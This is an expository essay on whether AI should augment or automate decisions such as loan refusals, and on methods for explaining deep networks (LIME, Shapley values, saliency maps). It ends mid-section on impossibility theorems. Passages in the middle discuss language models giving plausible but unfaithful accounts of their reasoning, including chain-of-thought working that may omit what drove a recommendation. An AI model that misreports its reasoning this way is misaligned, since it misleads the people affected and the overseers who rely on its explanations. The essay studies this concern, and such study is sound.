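# Augmentation or automation of decisions, and the limits of explaining deep learning

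## Deep networks in decision-making: the basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems augment or automate decisions about loans, medical treatment, bail and other matters. In augmentation, the system informs or assists a person, who makes the decision. In automation, the system decides individual cases itself. Many of these systems are deep neural networks, which can be more accurate than simpler statistical methods, but their outputs come without readable reasons. Whether a person must therefore stay in charge, as people often conclude, depends on which reasons are missing and who needs them.

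*What do we loose when machines take the decisions?* (Bolander, 2019) describes Lenddo, a company that scored borrowers on how they used their phones, including their messages, browsing and battery levels. In its trained model, average battery level correlated strongly with creditworthiness. The natural reading is that people who let their phones run down take more risks in general, but Bolander doubts that it is fair to refuse someone a loan for not keeping their phone charged. Suppose a lender with such a system turns down one of these applicants.

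### How a network arrives at a refusal

A lender could decide without machine learning by using a rule, such as refusing anyone whose repayments would exceed 40% of income, or a checklist that adds points for a steady job and subtracts them for missed payments. Some statistical models are nearly as easy to follow. Linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and a decision tree is a series of if-then questions. With any of these methods, a clerk could work out by hand how an applicant's figures led to a refusal.

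A deep network also works by arithmetic, but there is far more of it. The applicant enters as a row of numbers: income, debts, months in her current job, average battery level. A typical unit in the first layer multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the applicant's figures; the w's and b are adjustable. Each layer holds many such units, and their outputs become the inputs of the next layer. The last layer produces a single number, which the lender reads as the chance that the applicant will default. "Deep" means that there are several layers.

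Training sets the weights, which start out random. Engineers run the records of past borrowers through the network and compare each estimate with what the borrower went on to do. If the estimate was 0.7 for someone who repaid, it was too high, and calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would have reduced the error. The training program then moves every weight a little that way:

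new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

This procedure is called gradient descent. After many passes over the records, the estimates fit the known outcomes fairly well and, if training has gone as hoped, they fit the outcomes of new borrowers too.

The step that turns negative totals into zero is a large part of why nobody can read the finished network as a checklist. Without it, the layers would reduce to one sum with a single weight per input, and the weight on battery level would show how much a low battery counts. With it, a unit passes on a value only when its total is above zero, so whether battery level makes any difference inside that unit depends on the applicant's income, debts and everything else in the row. A low battery may raise the estimate for one applicant and lower it for another.

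The size of deep networks also makes them hard to understand. A small network with 50 inputs, two layers of 100 units and one output has 15,301 adjustable numbers, and its rule for refusing loans consists of all of them together. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion, according to *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. The paper also cites an estimate that people can take in only about seven rules at once. An engineer who has the weights can recompute a refusal exactly, but she has no description of the calculation short enough for anyone to reason with.

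The same feature makes mistakes hard to repair. Instagram's image filter once blocked a picture of a simnel cake, an Easter cake topped with marzipan balls, as unacceptable nudity. As Bolander points out, programmers can find the faulty line in hand-written code and change it. A network has no such line, so its owners can only train it on more labelled pictures, which may not fix the mistake.

### Stages of a decision, and degrees of automation

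A decision also involves several steps, which the choice between augmentation and automation can obscure. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives designers a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. It has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A lender can automate each stage lightly or heavily.

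| Stage | Light automation | Heavy automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | A clerk types in figures from payslips | The system pulls bank records and phone data |
| Analysing it | A spreadsheet adds up the applicant's debts | A network estimates her chance of default |
| Choosing | An officer decides with the estimate on screen | The system refuses anyone above a fixed risk |
| Acting | An officer writes to the applicant | The system sends the refusal and closes the file |

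The rows can vary independently. A bank might automate the first two almost completely and leave the third to an officer, which people usually call augmentation.

There are also degrees within the third row. An older scale, by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, has ten levels. At the lowest level, the person gets no help. At the next levels, the computer lists the options, narrows them, or recommends one. Around the middle, it carries out its recommendation if the person approves or, one level further, unless the person objects within a set time. At the top, it acts alone and ignores the person. Augmentation and automation are the ends of this range, and many real arrangements fall between them. An officer with thirty seconds to veto a refusal has some say in it, but less than an applicant would expect on hearing that a person was involved.

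Such scales are more useful for describing automation than for predicting its effects. Critics object that a single scale assumes every increase in automation reduces human control. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automated systems, agree with Kaber that models of this kind may poorly describe how operators behave in complex settings. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation changes the work people do as well as reducing it. For example, an officer who now reads a risk estimate instead of the whole file has a different job, even if her formal authority is the same.

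Financial firms in Britain are mostly cautious about letting AI act on its own. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate them, surveyed firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the firms that responded, 80% had deployed AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Only about 100 firms completed the questionnaire, and they were describing themselves. The 2024 survey counted uses of AI instead of firms. The Stack reported that 55% of those uses involved some automated decision-making and 2% were fully autonomous. The 2% figures from the two surveys measure different things, so they don't show a trend.

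### Explanations from outside and from the system itself

Bolander distinguishes two kinds of explainability that an answer could draw on if the refused applicant asks why. A decision has *explainability of* when some external means can establish what led to it. It has *explainability by* when whoever or whatever made the decision can explain it and, ideally, discuss it further.

He gives the example of a hedgehog crossing a busy street. Biologists who know enough about hedgehogs might explain why it took the risk, so explainability of the decision is possible, but explainability by the hedgehog is not. We would expect a person who ran across the same street to explain why. The explanation would be incomplete, because people cannot report everything that went into a choice, but they can usually name the main factors, partly because they use language to weigh their options.

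A deep network that outputs only a risk estimate cannot explain it, as in the hedgehog example. Outside tools can probe the network and show, for instance, that battery level raised the applicant's estimate the most. One tool Bolander mentions, LIME, marks the parts of a picture that counted most towards its label; on the simnel cake, he would expect it to mark the marzipan balls. This gives a useful hint about what went wrong, but the applicant still cannot ask the network whether a new phone would have changed the result. Bolander thinks people will probably need AI systems to be able to explain themselves before they can trust them as they trust each other, which is one of his reasons for caution about full automation.

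In 2019 such systems seemed a long way off. Bolander gave a passage of his own paper to GPT-2, an early language model, and asked it to continue. It produced a few sensible sentences about algorithms and their mistakes, followed by a garbled account of a battle from *Star Wars*. Current language models can hold long, coherent conversations, and they will give reasons for a loan refusal when asked.

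A language model is a deep network. Developers first train it to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of text. They then train it further, in part on people's ratings of its answers. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. The program usually draws one at random from the likely candidates, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Because of this random draw, the same question can get different answers, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note.

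Many current models also write out some working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Given the applicant's file, a model might list her income and debts, note a missed payment and only then recommend a refusal. Each new token depends on the text so far, so the working can affect the recommendation, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. But the model selects each token through a computation that uses its weights, and nothing guarantees that the working will mention whatever determined the recommendation. A system that produces fluent text about its decisions therefore may or may not have "explainability by" in Bolander's sense.

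### Faithful and plausible explanations

The lender's letter might tell the applicant that her debts were too high for her income. She may well accept this, because it is a respectable reason. But if the estimate actually depended on her phone battery, the letter is wrong about the one thing it was supposed to report. It would have been accurate to tell her that her phone battery is usually flat, but she would not have taken that reason seriously.

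Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms for assessing explanations of a model's output. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately describes the process that produced the output. It can have either property without the other. If engineers train a second model to imitate explanations written by people, its explanations will tend to sound right but may not match what the original model did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that she takes to be the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since it has legal consequences and gives her no reason to doubt it.

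Explanations can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model, so better decisions are not evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a tool that supposedly highlights the words in a text that mattered to a model. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust the model's output when punctuation is highlighted, and their decisions improve. Yet every highlight is false, because none of the highlighted words or punctuation marks had any special role in the output.

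Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it either, since anyone who understood the model well enough to check it would not need it. Testing faithfulness takes experiments on the model. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against classifying explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so a critic can always find inputs for which it departs from what the model does. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input. For example, a tool's explanations might be faithful enough for salaried applicants but not for the self-employed.

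Language models make the distinction more pressing because training leads them to produce plausible text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) calls their explanations of themselves plausible by default and conjectures that training on human ratings may make those explanations less faithful. The same concern applies to newer tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) gives the example of a description of a model as deciding to soften bad news, which is highly plausible but could still be unfaithful.

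### Who is asking

An explanation can be faithful to the model and still be wrong for the person who receives it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) lists six roles that people can have around a machine learning system, including the engineers who build it and the people whose records were used to train it. For a decision like the refusal, the most important people are the decision-maker, the person affected by the decision, and the auditor.

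The loan officer has to decide whether to accept this particular estimate. If she learns that it was based largely on battery level, she can ask about the phone, find out that it is six years old, and give the estimate less weight. This assumes that she makes the decision. In Tomsett and colleagues' loan scenario, senior employees have decided in advance how the lender will act on the system's output, and the employee who deals with the customer only passes on the result. A bank that works this way has automated the decision, even if an employee delivers it.

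The applicant wants to know why she was refused, and perhaps to contest the refusal or do better next time. The model's weights would not help her. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that a layperson may be better served by a statement of what would have changed the outcome, for example that the bank would have approved a mortgage if the customer's average debt had been 15% lower. Such explanations can set her interests against the lender's. If she learns that her phone's battery level affects her score, she can raise the score by leaving the phone plugged in, without becoming more likely to repay.

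An auditor, who might work for a financial regulator or an ombudsman, may need to examine thousands of refusals months later, for instance to see whether battery level is standing in for poverty or age. Tomsett and colleagues would require the lender either to have stored each decision with its explanation or to be able to regenerate the explanation exactly, and if the auditor wants to test altered applications, they would require the system to respond as it would have at the time. That may be very expensive for a lender that keeps updating its model.

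We can't tell much from these roles about what a given person can understand. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) argues that sorting people by role confuses their expertise with their needs, and proposes describing what they know separately from the context in which they know it. For example, an applicant may be a statistician, and the loan officer may know nothing about neural networks but a great deal about how people in her town fall behind on their payments.

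## Should the decision stay with a person?

A lender that worries about its network's refusals can put a loan officer between the network and the applicant. Zanardelli (2025), in *The human-machine paradox*, observes that managers widely assume such an arrangement to be a safe harbour from the risks of full automation. The usual argument for it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Important decisions about people need reasons that others can check and contest.
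2. Deep networks cannot supply such reasons.
3. People can.
4. Therefore AI should advise, and people should decide.

### The argument from unexplained reasoning

Bolander supports each of these steps, though he does not set them out this way. A prisoner seeking parole, or an unemployed person sent on a particular scheme, may reasonably ask for the reasons behind the decision. He considers an unexplained answer a problem even when the system is almost always right. To support the other two premises, he contrasts the hedgehog, which cannot explain itself, with a person, who usually can. Where AI is not yet good enough for full automation, he suggests using it to advise the people who decide.

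He also proposes two conditions for deploying AI, which he calls demanding but reasonable. When AI takes over all or part of a task, the results should be at least as good as before in every respect. AI should also always increase transparency, fairness and explainability. Both conditions cover partial automation, so they still apply if a lender has an officer approve each refusal.

Taken literally, the conditions would rule out one of Bolander's own success stories. The Danish company Corti built a system that listens to emergency calls and warns the call handler when it detects signs of cardiac arrest. It misses some arrests and raises false alarms, but handlers who use it catch more arrests than before, though they also send a few unnecessary ambulances. The system doesn't explain its warnings, but no explanation is lost, because handlers couldn't say exactly which sounds made them suspicious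 either. The wasted ambulance trips are a worse result in one respect, and Bolander accepts them because the gain is worth it. If a gain in one respect can outweigh a loss in another, a system that explains nothing might make up for it by being more accurate.

Bolander would not necessarily call a driverless car better than a human driver because it crashes less often, if nobody can make sense of the crashes it still has. By contrast, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as safer than human drivers and resistance to them as an obstacle to progress. For cars, Bolander's rule looks too strict, because an explanation of the remaining crashes is worth less than the lives saved. Explanations matter more for loans and parole, where the person affected can use one to get a wrong decision reversed.

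Several of Bolander's claims about what networks can do are out of date. In 2019 he thought adding pictures to a language model's training would most likely require too much data and computing power to be feasible. He also thought engineers would have to program in abilities such as logical reasoning and planning, since these had not emerged as networks grew. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, more than half of them about pictures. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and models almost always solved the questions on logical deduction.

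His warnings about data have held up better. A network still learns whatever correlations its records contain, causal or not. The premise about networks needs rewording, however, because language models can give reasons for their answers, but a lender cannot assume that those reasons reflect how the model reached them.

### Responsibility, context and bargaining power

Responsibility is one reason to keep a person in charge that would remain even if a network's decisions could be explained perfectly. Raisch and Krakowski (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Management*, argue that responsibility requires intentions, which machines lack, and that people can take responsibility for a task only if they keep some involvement in it and some control over it. On this view, signing a refusal letter does not make an officer responsible for the refusal if the officer had no power to change it. Raisch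 and Krakowski also cite experiments in which people with overall responsibility for a process checked more carefully and considered more information.

That is a good reason to make somebody responsible, but it doesn't follow that somebody must decide every case. A bank executive who sets the risk threshold, watches the results and can switch the system off is involved and has control. She could answer for ten thousand automated refusals, perhaps better than an officer who has thirty seconds for each.

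Context is a stronger reason to keep the decision with a person when that person has information the system lacks. Bolander describes a 2017 project in which the cinema chain Nordisk Film and the IT University of Copenhagen trained a network to predict how well films would sell. The network was given each film's budget, cast, reviews, marketing and online attention, and much other data. Its predictions were far less accurate than those of the company's own experts, who could judge a film's quality and audience by watching it. Similarly, a dermatologist can touch a patient's skin and learn things that a network trained on photographs has no access to.

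This advantage shrinks as more information becomes machine-readable. It also depends on the person having the extra information. A loan officer may have it after meeting the applicant, but not if she has only the figures given to the network.

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, gives an economic reason for augmentation. The title refers to Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Brynjolfsson argues that machines that copy what workers already do become substitutes for them, and the workers lose economic and political bargaining power. If machines instead enable people to do new things, the people remain indispensable and can insist on a share of the proceeds. A fully automated economy could still share its wealth widely. The trap is that those who lived on the payments would be in a weak position if the owners of the machines decided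 to stop paying.

Brynjolfsson thinks that researchers, businesses and governments all lean too far towards automation. Researchers like to copy human skills because they already know that the task is possible. A manager can replace a worker with a machine without redesigning the business. In the United States, the top federal tax rate in 2021 was 37% on wages but 20% on long-term capital gains, which favours firms that employ fewer people. Brynjolfsson also doubts that automation creates the most value. He points out that if the ancient Greeks had automated all their work, they would have had leisure and unlimited clay pots, but their health and living standards would have stayed far below ours.

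*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) calls Brynjolfsson's distinction between augmentation and automation vague and under-tested. It also disputes his example of Amazon, which reinvented the bookshop instead of giving existing shops robot cashiers. Brynjolfsson counts this as augmentation, but it is doubtful whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. The paper's criticism is directed instead at an economic system that concentrates the gains from automation.

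The Turing Trap's argument has limited force for loan decisions. It concerns the officer's position more than the applicant's, and it assumes that the officer contributes something the bank cannot get from the network. If she only approves the network's refusals, she is easy to replace and has little bargaining power.

### The case for automation

Psychologists compared formulas with expert judgement long before deep learning. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl asked whether a trained person who weighs information informally predicts better than a fixed rule that uses the same information and reflects how past cases turned out. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews later evidence and explains why it so often favours the rule.

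The earliest comparison Meehl found came from Illinois in the 1920s, where the sociologist Ernest Burgess tried to predict which prisoners would break their parole. He scored each man 0 or 1 on 21 factors, such as age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job, and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points in their favour committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five points. Burgess then compared his method with the judgement of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men.

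| Who predicted | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's score | 86% | 51% |

The score did about as well as the better psychiatrist in each column. It also covered every man, while the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain" in the hard cases.

Later reviews found the same pattern in many fields. Grove and colleagues collected 136 comparisons in 2000. The rule was better by about five percentage points or more in 46% of them, the two were close in 48%, and the experts were clearly better in fewer than 6%. In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues compiled 48 comparisons, of which 52% favoured statistics and 10% the experts.

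Recht thinks that this result follows almost automatically from the way researchers score the contest. Suppose they group together all the applicants whose files are identical, and let q be the share of a group that defaults. If they penalise each prediction p by its squared distance from the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), the average penalty in the group is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

This is lowest when p equals q, so the best forecast for everyone in the group is the group's default rate. Past records give a good estimate of that rate as long as new applicants resemble earlier ones.

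The same thing happens with yes-or-no predictions. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files and 20 of them will default. A rule that predicts repayment for all of them makes 20 mistakes. An officer who tries to pick out the 20 defaulters from the files alone will find four on average. She will also flag 16 people who would have repaid and miss 16 who default, which makes 32 mistakes. Trying to treat people as individuals makes her less accurate than the rule, because nothing in the files distinguishes them.

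She needs information from outside the files, as in Meehl's most famous example. A statistical table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table still gives a 90% chance that he will go, while anyone who knows about the leg would put it near zero.

Meehl accepted that experts may notice such things, but he wanted someone to count how often they are right when they say a case is different. If their exceptions turn out worse than the table, the sensible course is to ignore them, and so "always the actuary will have the final word". A bank could do this by recording every case in which a loan officer wants to depart from the score, along with the officer's reason, and comparing the outcomes later. The records might show that some officers are good at spotting real exceptions and that others claim far too many.

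Meehl's claim was narrower than his reputation suggests, covering only questions with a few possible answers and data that a machine can read. He thought expert judgement indispensable for open-ended questions. Experts may also be needed to produce the data, for example by observing how a patient behaves. Recht adds that rules become less accurate as populations change, and that some medical risk scores become ineffective within years but stay in use for decades. He also objects to basing every decision on averages, since the person affected cares more about her own case.

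Consistency is another argument for automation, though its strength depends on the system. Bolander reports that when LEO Innovation Lab, a Danish company, asked specialists to label pictures of possible psoriasis, some gave the same picture different labels on different occasions. A fixed formula gives identical files the same score, but language models don't always answer consistently. Each question in Kelly and colleagues' test has four versions, which differ in details such as names or layout. When the researchers required correct answers on four tries at every version, the average score for the five best models fell to 85.8%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from answers that changed between tries. People got 90.8% of the original versions right, but each person answered only once, and the researchers had already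 dropped questions that too many people failed. The test therefore doesn't establish whether people are more consistent than the models.

Having an officer read every file also makes each loan more expensive. Labour is the largest item in almost every company's budget, as Brynjolfsson notes. Borrowers may face higher charges or longer waits, so keeping a person in charge has to do enough good to justify the expense.

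Finally, human reasons are less accessible than the argument for augmentation assumes. Meehl defined clinical judgement as whatever informal process goes on in a specialist's head, and Recht says clinicians cannot cleanly explain the decisions that result. People also misreport their own reasons. Przegalinska, in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, objects that critics of AI compare it with idealised human judgement. She cites Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, in which an organisation's routines kept its staff from seeing that something was going wrong. An algorithm at least leaves a record that outsiders can examine and compare across cases.

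This only partly weakens the premise that people can supply reasons. An officer who says the applicant's debts are too high may be wrong about what swayed her, but she has still committed herself to a reason. The applicant can show that one of the debts is already paid off and ask her to reconsider, or ask why a neighbour with larger debts got a loan. Contesting a decision requires someone who will respond to such challenges and has the power to change the outcome, even if she lacks perfect insight into her own mind.

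### How augmentation turns into automation

Raisch and Krakowski argue that an organisation cannot choose augmentation once and keep it. At any moment a task is either automated or not, but over time each arrangement tends to lead to the other. They call this the automation-augmentation paradox.

In their two main examples, people taught an AI system until it could work without them. At JP Morgan Chase, experienced recruiters worked with a system for a year to find out which facts about job candidates predicted good performance, and to remove predictors that were biased or socially unacceptable. The bank then automated the assessment of candidates. At Symrise, a fragrance company, perfumers spent two years refining a model based on 1.7 million fragrances, after which the company let it generate new formulas by itself.

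Automating one task also created new work for people in the tasks around it. Symrise's perfumers now enter the customer's wishes before the system runs, choose among its formulas, and use it iteratively to adjust the dosage of each ingredient. Automation may also be temporary. If bankers come to need data-science skills that earlier recruits did not have, records of those recruits will no longer predict who does well, and the recruiters will have to return to the task.

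Raisch and Krakowski warn that a company that automates too eagerly may lose the expertise it would need to change course. Relying too heavily on augmentation is also risky, because it is expensive, often fails and preserves human biases, and managers may spend more on it to justify what they have already spent. They advise companies to move deliberately between automation and augmentation while people keep overall responsibility.

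Raisch and Krakowski illustrate their argument for the paradox with two companies, which are too few to establish how often one arrangement turns into the other. Part of the argument is also out of date. They expected people to remain involved partly because a machine could do only the task it was trained for, but one language model can now handle many tasks. Their point about time still matters for the loan officer. Each file she decides can become training data for a system that replaces her, and if she stops assessing files herself, she will gradually get worse at judging whether the system is right.

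### The missing premise

Suppose the bank keeps the loan officer in charge, and the network estimates a 70% chance that an applicant will default, but nobody can explain why. If that is a good reason not to let the network refuse the loan, it is also a problem for the officer, because she gets the same number without an explanation. If she follows it and refuses the loan, neither she nor the applicant can examine the basis for the refusal. If she rejects it, she needs some reason to think it is wrong.

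So the argument for augmentation also depends on people being able to spot the AI's errors by other means. If they can't, letting an officer overrule the system may do harm. If a network is right about 90 of 100 applicants and an officer reverses 20 of its yes-or-no recommendations at random, on average she corrects two mistakes and turns 18 correct recommendations into wrong ones, which leaves 74 correct. Only one recommendation in ten is wrong, but more than half of the ones she reverses must be wrong for her to improve on the network.

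An officer might check the network's estimate independently by assessing the file before she sees the estimate or by finding out something the network doesn't know. The check is most useful if she and the system tend to make different mistakes, and there is some evidence that they do. Kelly and colleagues found a negative correlation (−0.64) between human and model accuracy across types of question. People did worst on logical deduction, while models had particular trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people find easy. An officer might therefore be good at catching a misread payslip and poor at catching a flaw in a long calculation. However, the researchers chose these short puzzles because some model had failed them, so the result may not carry over to credit decisions.

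A second AI system would be a cheaper independent judge, but models' mistakes overlap. In one set of four closely related spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three caused few problems. Agreement between two models is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

A track record is another substitute for reasons. People trust thermometers without understanding them because thermometers have proved right before. A bank can similarly check how many applicants with a 70% estimate went on to default, but it needs outcomes from its own customers to do so. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe a sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A lender also never learns whether the people it refused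 would have repaid.

Even an excellent record shows only how often errors occur, not whether the recommendation in front of the officer is one of them. Success on very similar cases helps less than one might expect. When one of the 12 best models in Kelly and colleagues' test made mistakes on a set of four related questions, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly on every try.

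The most direct method is to check the result. A programmer can run the code that a model has written, and an ambulance crew finds out within minutes whether Corti's warning was correct. Neither needs to know how the system reached its output. But Kapoor and colleagues see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. Checking is therefore easiest on the tasks that AI systems already do best. On tasks they do less well, an expert may need as long to check the result as to do the work, and the result of a loan or parole decision may not be known for years.

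These methods can make the officer's decision more accurate, but they don't give the applicant a reason. An applicant who is told "Our system is usually right about people like you" has nothing to contest. The officer has to find reasons that don't depend on the network's estimate. If the network's warning leads her to reread the file and she finds three missed payments, she can check them against the bank's records and the applicant can dispute them. The reason for the network's warning then doesn't matter to the applicant, provided that the officer would have refused the loan because of those payments alone.

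## Explaining a network's decision from outside

The network's output doesn't include reasons, but the lender can run as many altered applications through the network as it wants, and the lender's engineers can read every number inside. Many methods summarize the findings as a feature attribution, a score for each input that is meant to show how much that input contributed to one output.

### LIME

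Even a very crooked function looks nearly straight over a short enough stretch. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations), which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, uses this to explain one output at a time. It needs only a model's outputs, so it works on any kind of model. To explain the refusal, the lender would take these steps:

1. Make a few thousand copies of the application and change the figures in each copy at random.
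2. Run every copy through the network and record the estimates.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the real application.
4. Fit a linear model with only a few inputs to the estimates, so that the closest copies count most.

In symbols, step 4 finds the linear model g that minimises

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + a penalty for each input that g uses

Here f is the network, z runs over the copies, and π(z) is the weight of copy z. The coefficients of g are the explanation. If the coefficient for battery level is −0.004, each extra percentage point of charge lowers the estimated chance of default by about 0.004 for applications similar to this one. For text, the copies leave out words instead of changing numbers.

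LIME can reveal faults in a model that scores high on accuracy. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a well-known case in which a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) sorted newsgroup messages into Christian and atheist ones. The forest classified 92.4% of the test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied partly on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", which happened to be much more common in one group. The forest could not have distinguished Christian from atheist messages taken from anywhere else.

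The explanation depends on how much the copies differ from the original. Suppose the network's estimate is high and constant for battery levels below 20% and falls steadily above that, and the applicant's average is 10%. If the copies stay within five points of her average, battery level gets a coefficient of zero. If they range from 0% to 100%, it gets a clearly negative one. Both coefficients are correct for their range, but she would conclude from the first that her battery level didn't matter and from the second that it did.

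The coefficients also vary by chance, since a second batch of random copies gives slightly different ones. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook this kind of uncertainty. Some copies also describe people who could hardly exist, such as an applicant with no income who repays £3,000 a month. The network's training data included no such people, so its estimates for them mean little, yet those estimates still influence the fit.

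### Shapley values

Shapley values need a baseline, which is some other case to compare the applicant with, but not a neighbourhood. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between the applicant's estimate and the baseline's among the inputs.

The calculation starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time. Each switch changes the output by some amount. Because that amount can depend on which inputs have already changed, the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

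φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i. There are n inputs, |S| is the number in S, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The second is the change in the model's output when input i is added to S.

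The model f = x₁ × x₂ multiplies two inputs, so its output for (1, 1) is 1. The table shows how much switching each input from its baseline value to its actual value adds to the output, for two baselines that both give an output of 0.

| Order of switching | Baseline (0, 0): x₁ adds | Baseline (0, 0): x₂ adds | Baseline (0, 1): x₁ adds | Baseline (0, 1): x₂ adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
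| x₂ first | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |

The inputs share the credit equally when (1, 1) is compared with (0, 0). The first input gets all the credit when the comparison is with (0, 1), because the second already has the right value. LIME, with copies spread evenly around (1, 1), would give both inputs a coefficient of 1, because a small change in either changes the product by the same amount. All three answers are correct descriptions of the same multiplication.

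For the loan, the baseline might be the average applicant, a typical successful applicant or a row of zeros. The lender can change the explanation by choosing a different baseline, without changing the network. Shapley proved that his division is the only one that meets a short list of reasonable conditions, such as giving nothing to a member who never adds anything. The proof takes v as given, and the choice of baseline is part of v, so the proof doesn't justify that choice. People often cite the proof as a reason to trust SHAP, the most widely used version for machine learning.

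Exact values also take a lot of computation. With 50 inputs, there are more than a quadrillion sets to evaluate, so SHAP usually uses a sample of them.

Inputs that rise and fall together cause a deeper problem. Suppose income and monthly card spending are almost perfectly correlated among the lender's customers. A network can then predict equally well by relying mostly on income or mostly on spending, and its random starting weights may determine which one it relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of the inputs can then be faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking must put income first for one network and spending first for an equally good one, so it changes when the lender retrains. A stable ranking is wrong about one of the networks. The lender can avoid both faults by declaring a tie, but then the ranking is no longer complete. For an applicant,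 "your income and spending taken together" is probably the better reason.

### Saliency maps

A picture has thousands of inputs, so researchers usually display its attributions as a saliency map, in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores. The simplest map uses the slope of the output with respect to each pixel. Guided backpropagation discards negative slopes on the way back through the network, which gives cleaner pictures. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the real picture and adds up the slopes along the way. (For the multiplication above, it gives the same answers as Shapley values: 1/2 and 1/2, or 1 and 0.)

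In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys the network's ability to recognise anything, so a map that explains recognition should change substantially. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

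The plain slope passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with GradCAM. The maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result, with positive and negative scores scrambled almost at once but the outline of a bird still visible after the researchers had randomised many layers.

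The outline remains because integrated gradients multiplies slopes by pixel values. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so the map shows the digit's shape whatever the network does. Adebayo and colleagues got similar-looking pictures from an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained network.

A doctor who judged these maps by eye could easily have accepted the ones that failed. As the researchers point out, a map of a CT scan that stays the same when diagnoses are assigned at random can't explain how scans relate to diagnoses. Passing shows only that a map depends on the network's weights, and the map may still describe their effect wrongly.

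### What the impossibility theorems rule out

The refused applicant may want to know whether paying off some of her debts would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a large class of attributions cannot be relied on to answer this. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output over the baseline.
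- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, with some of the baseline outside the range she is asking about. Finally, it assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave one way inside that range and another outside it, as ordinary neural networks are.

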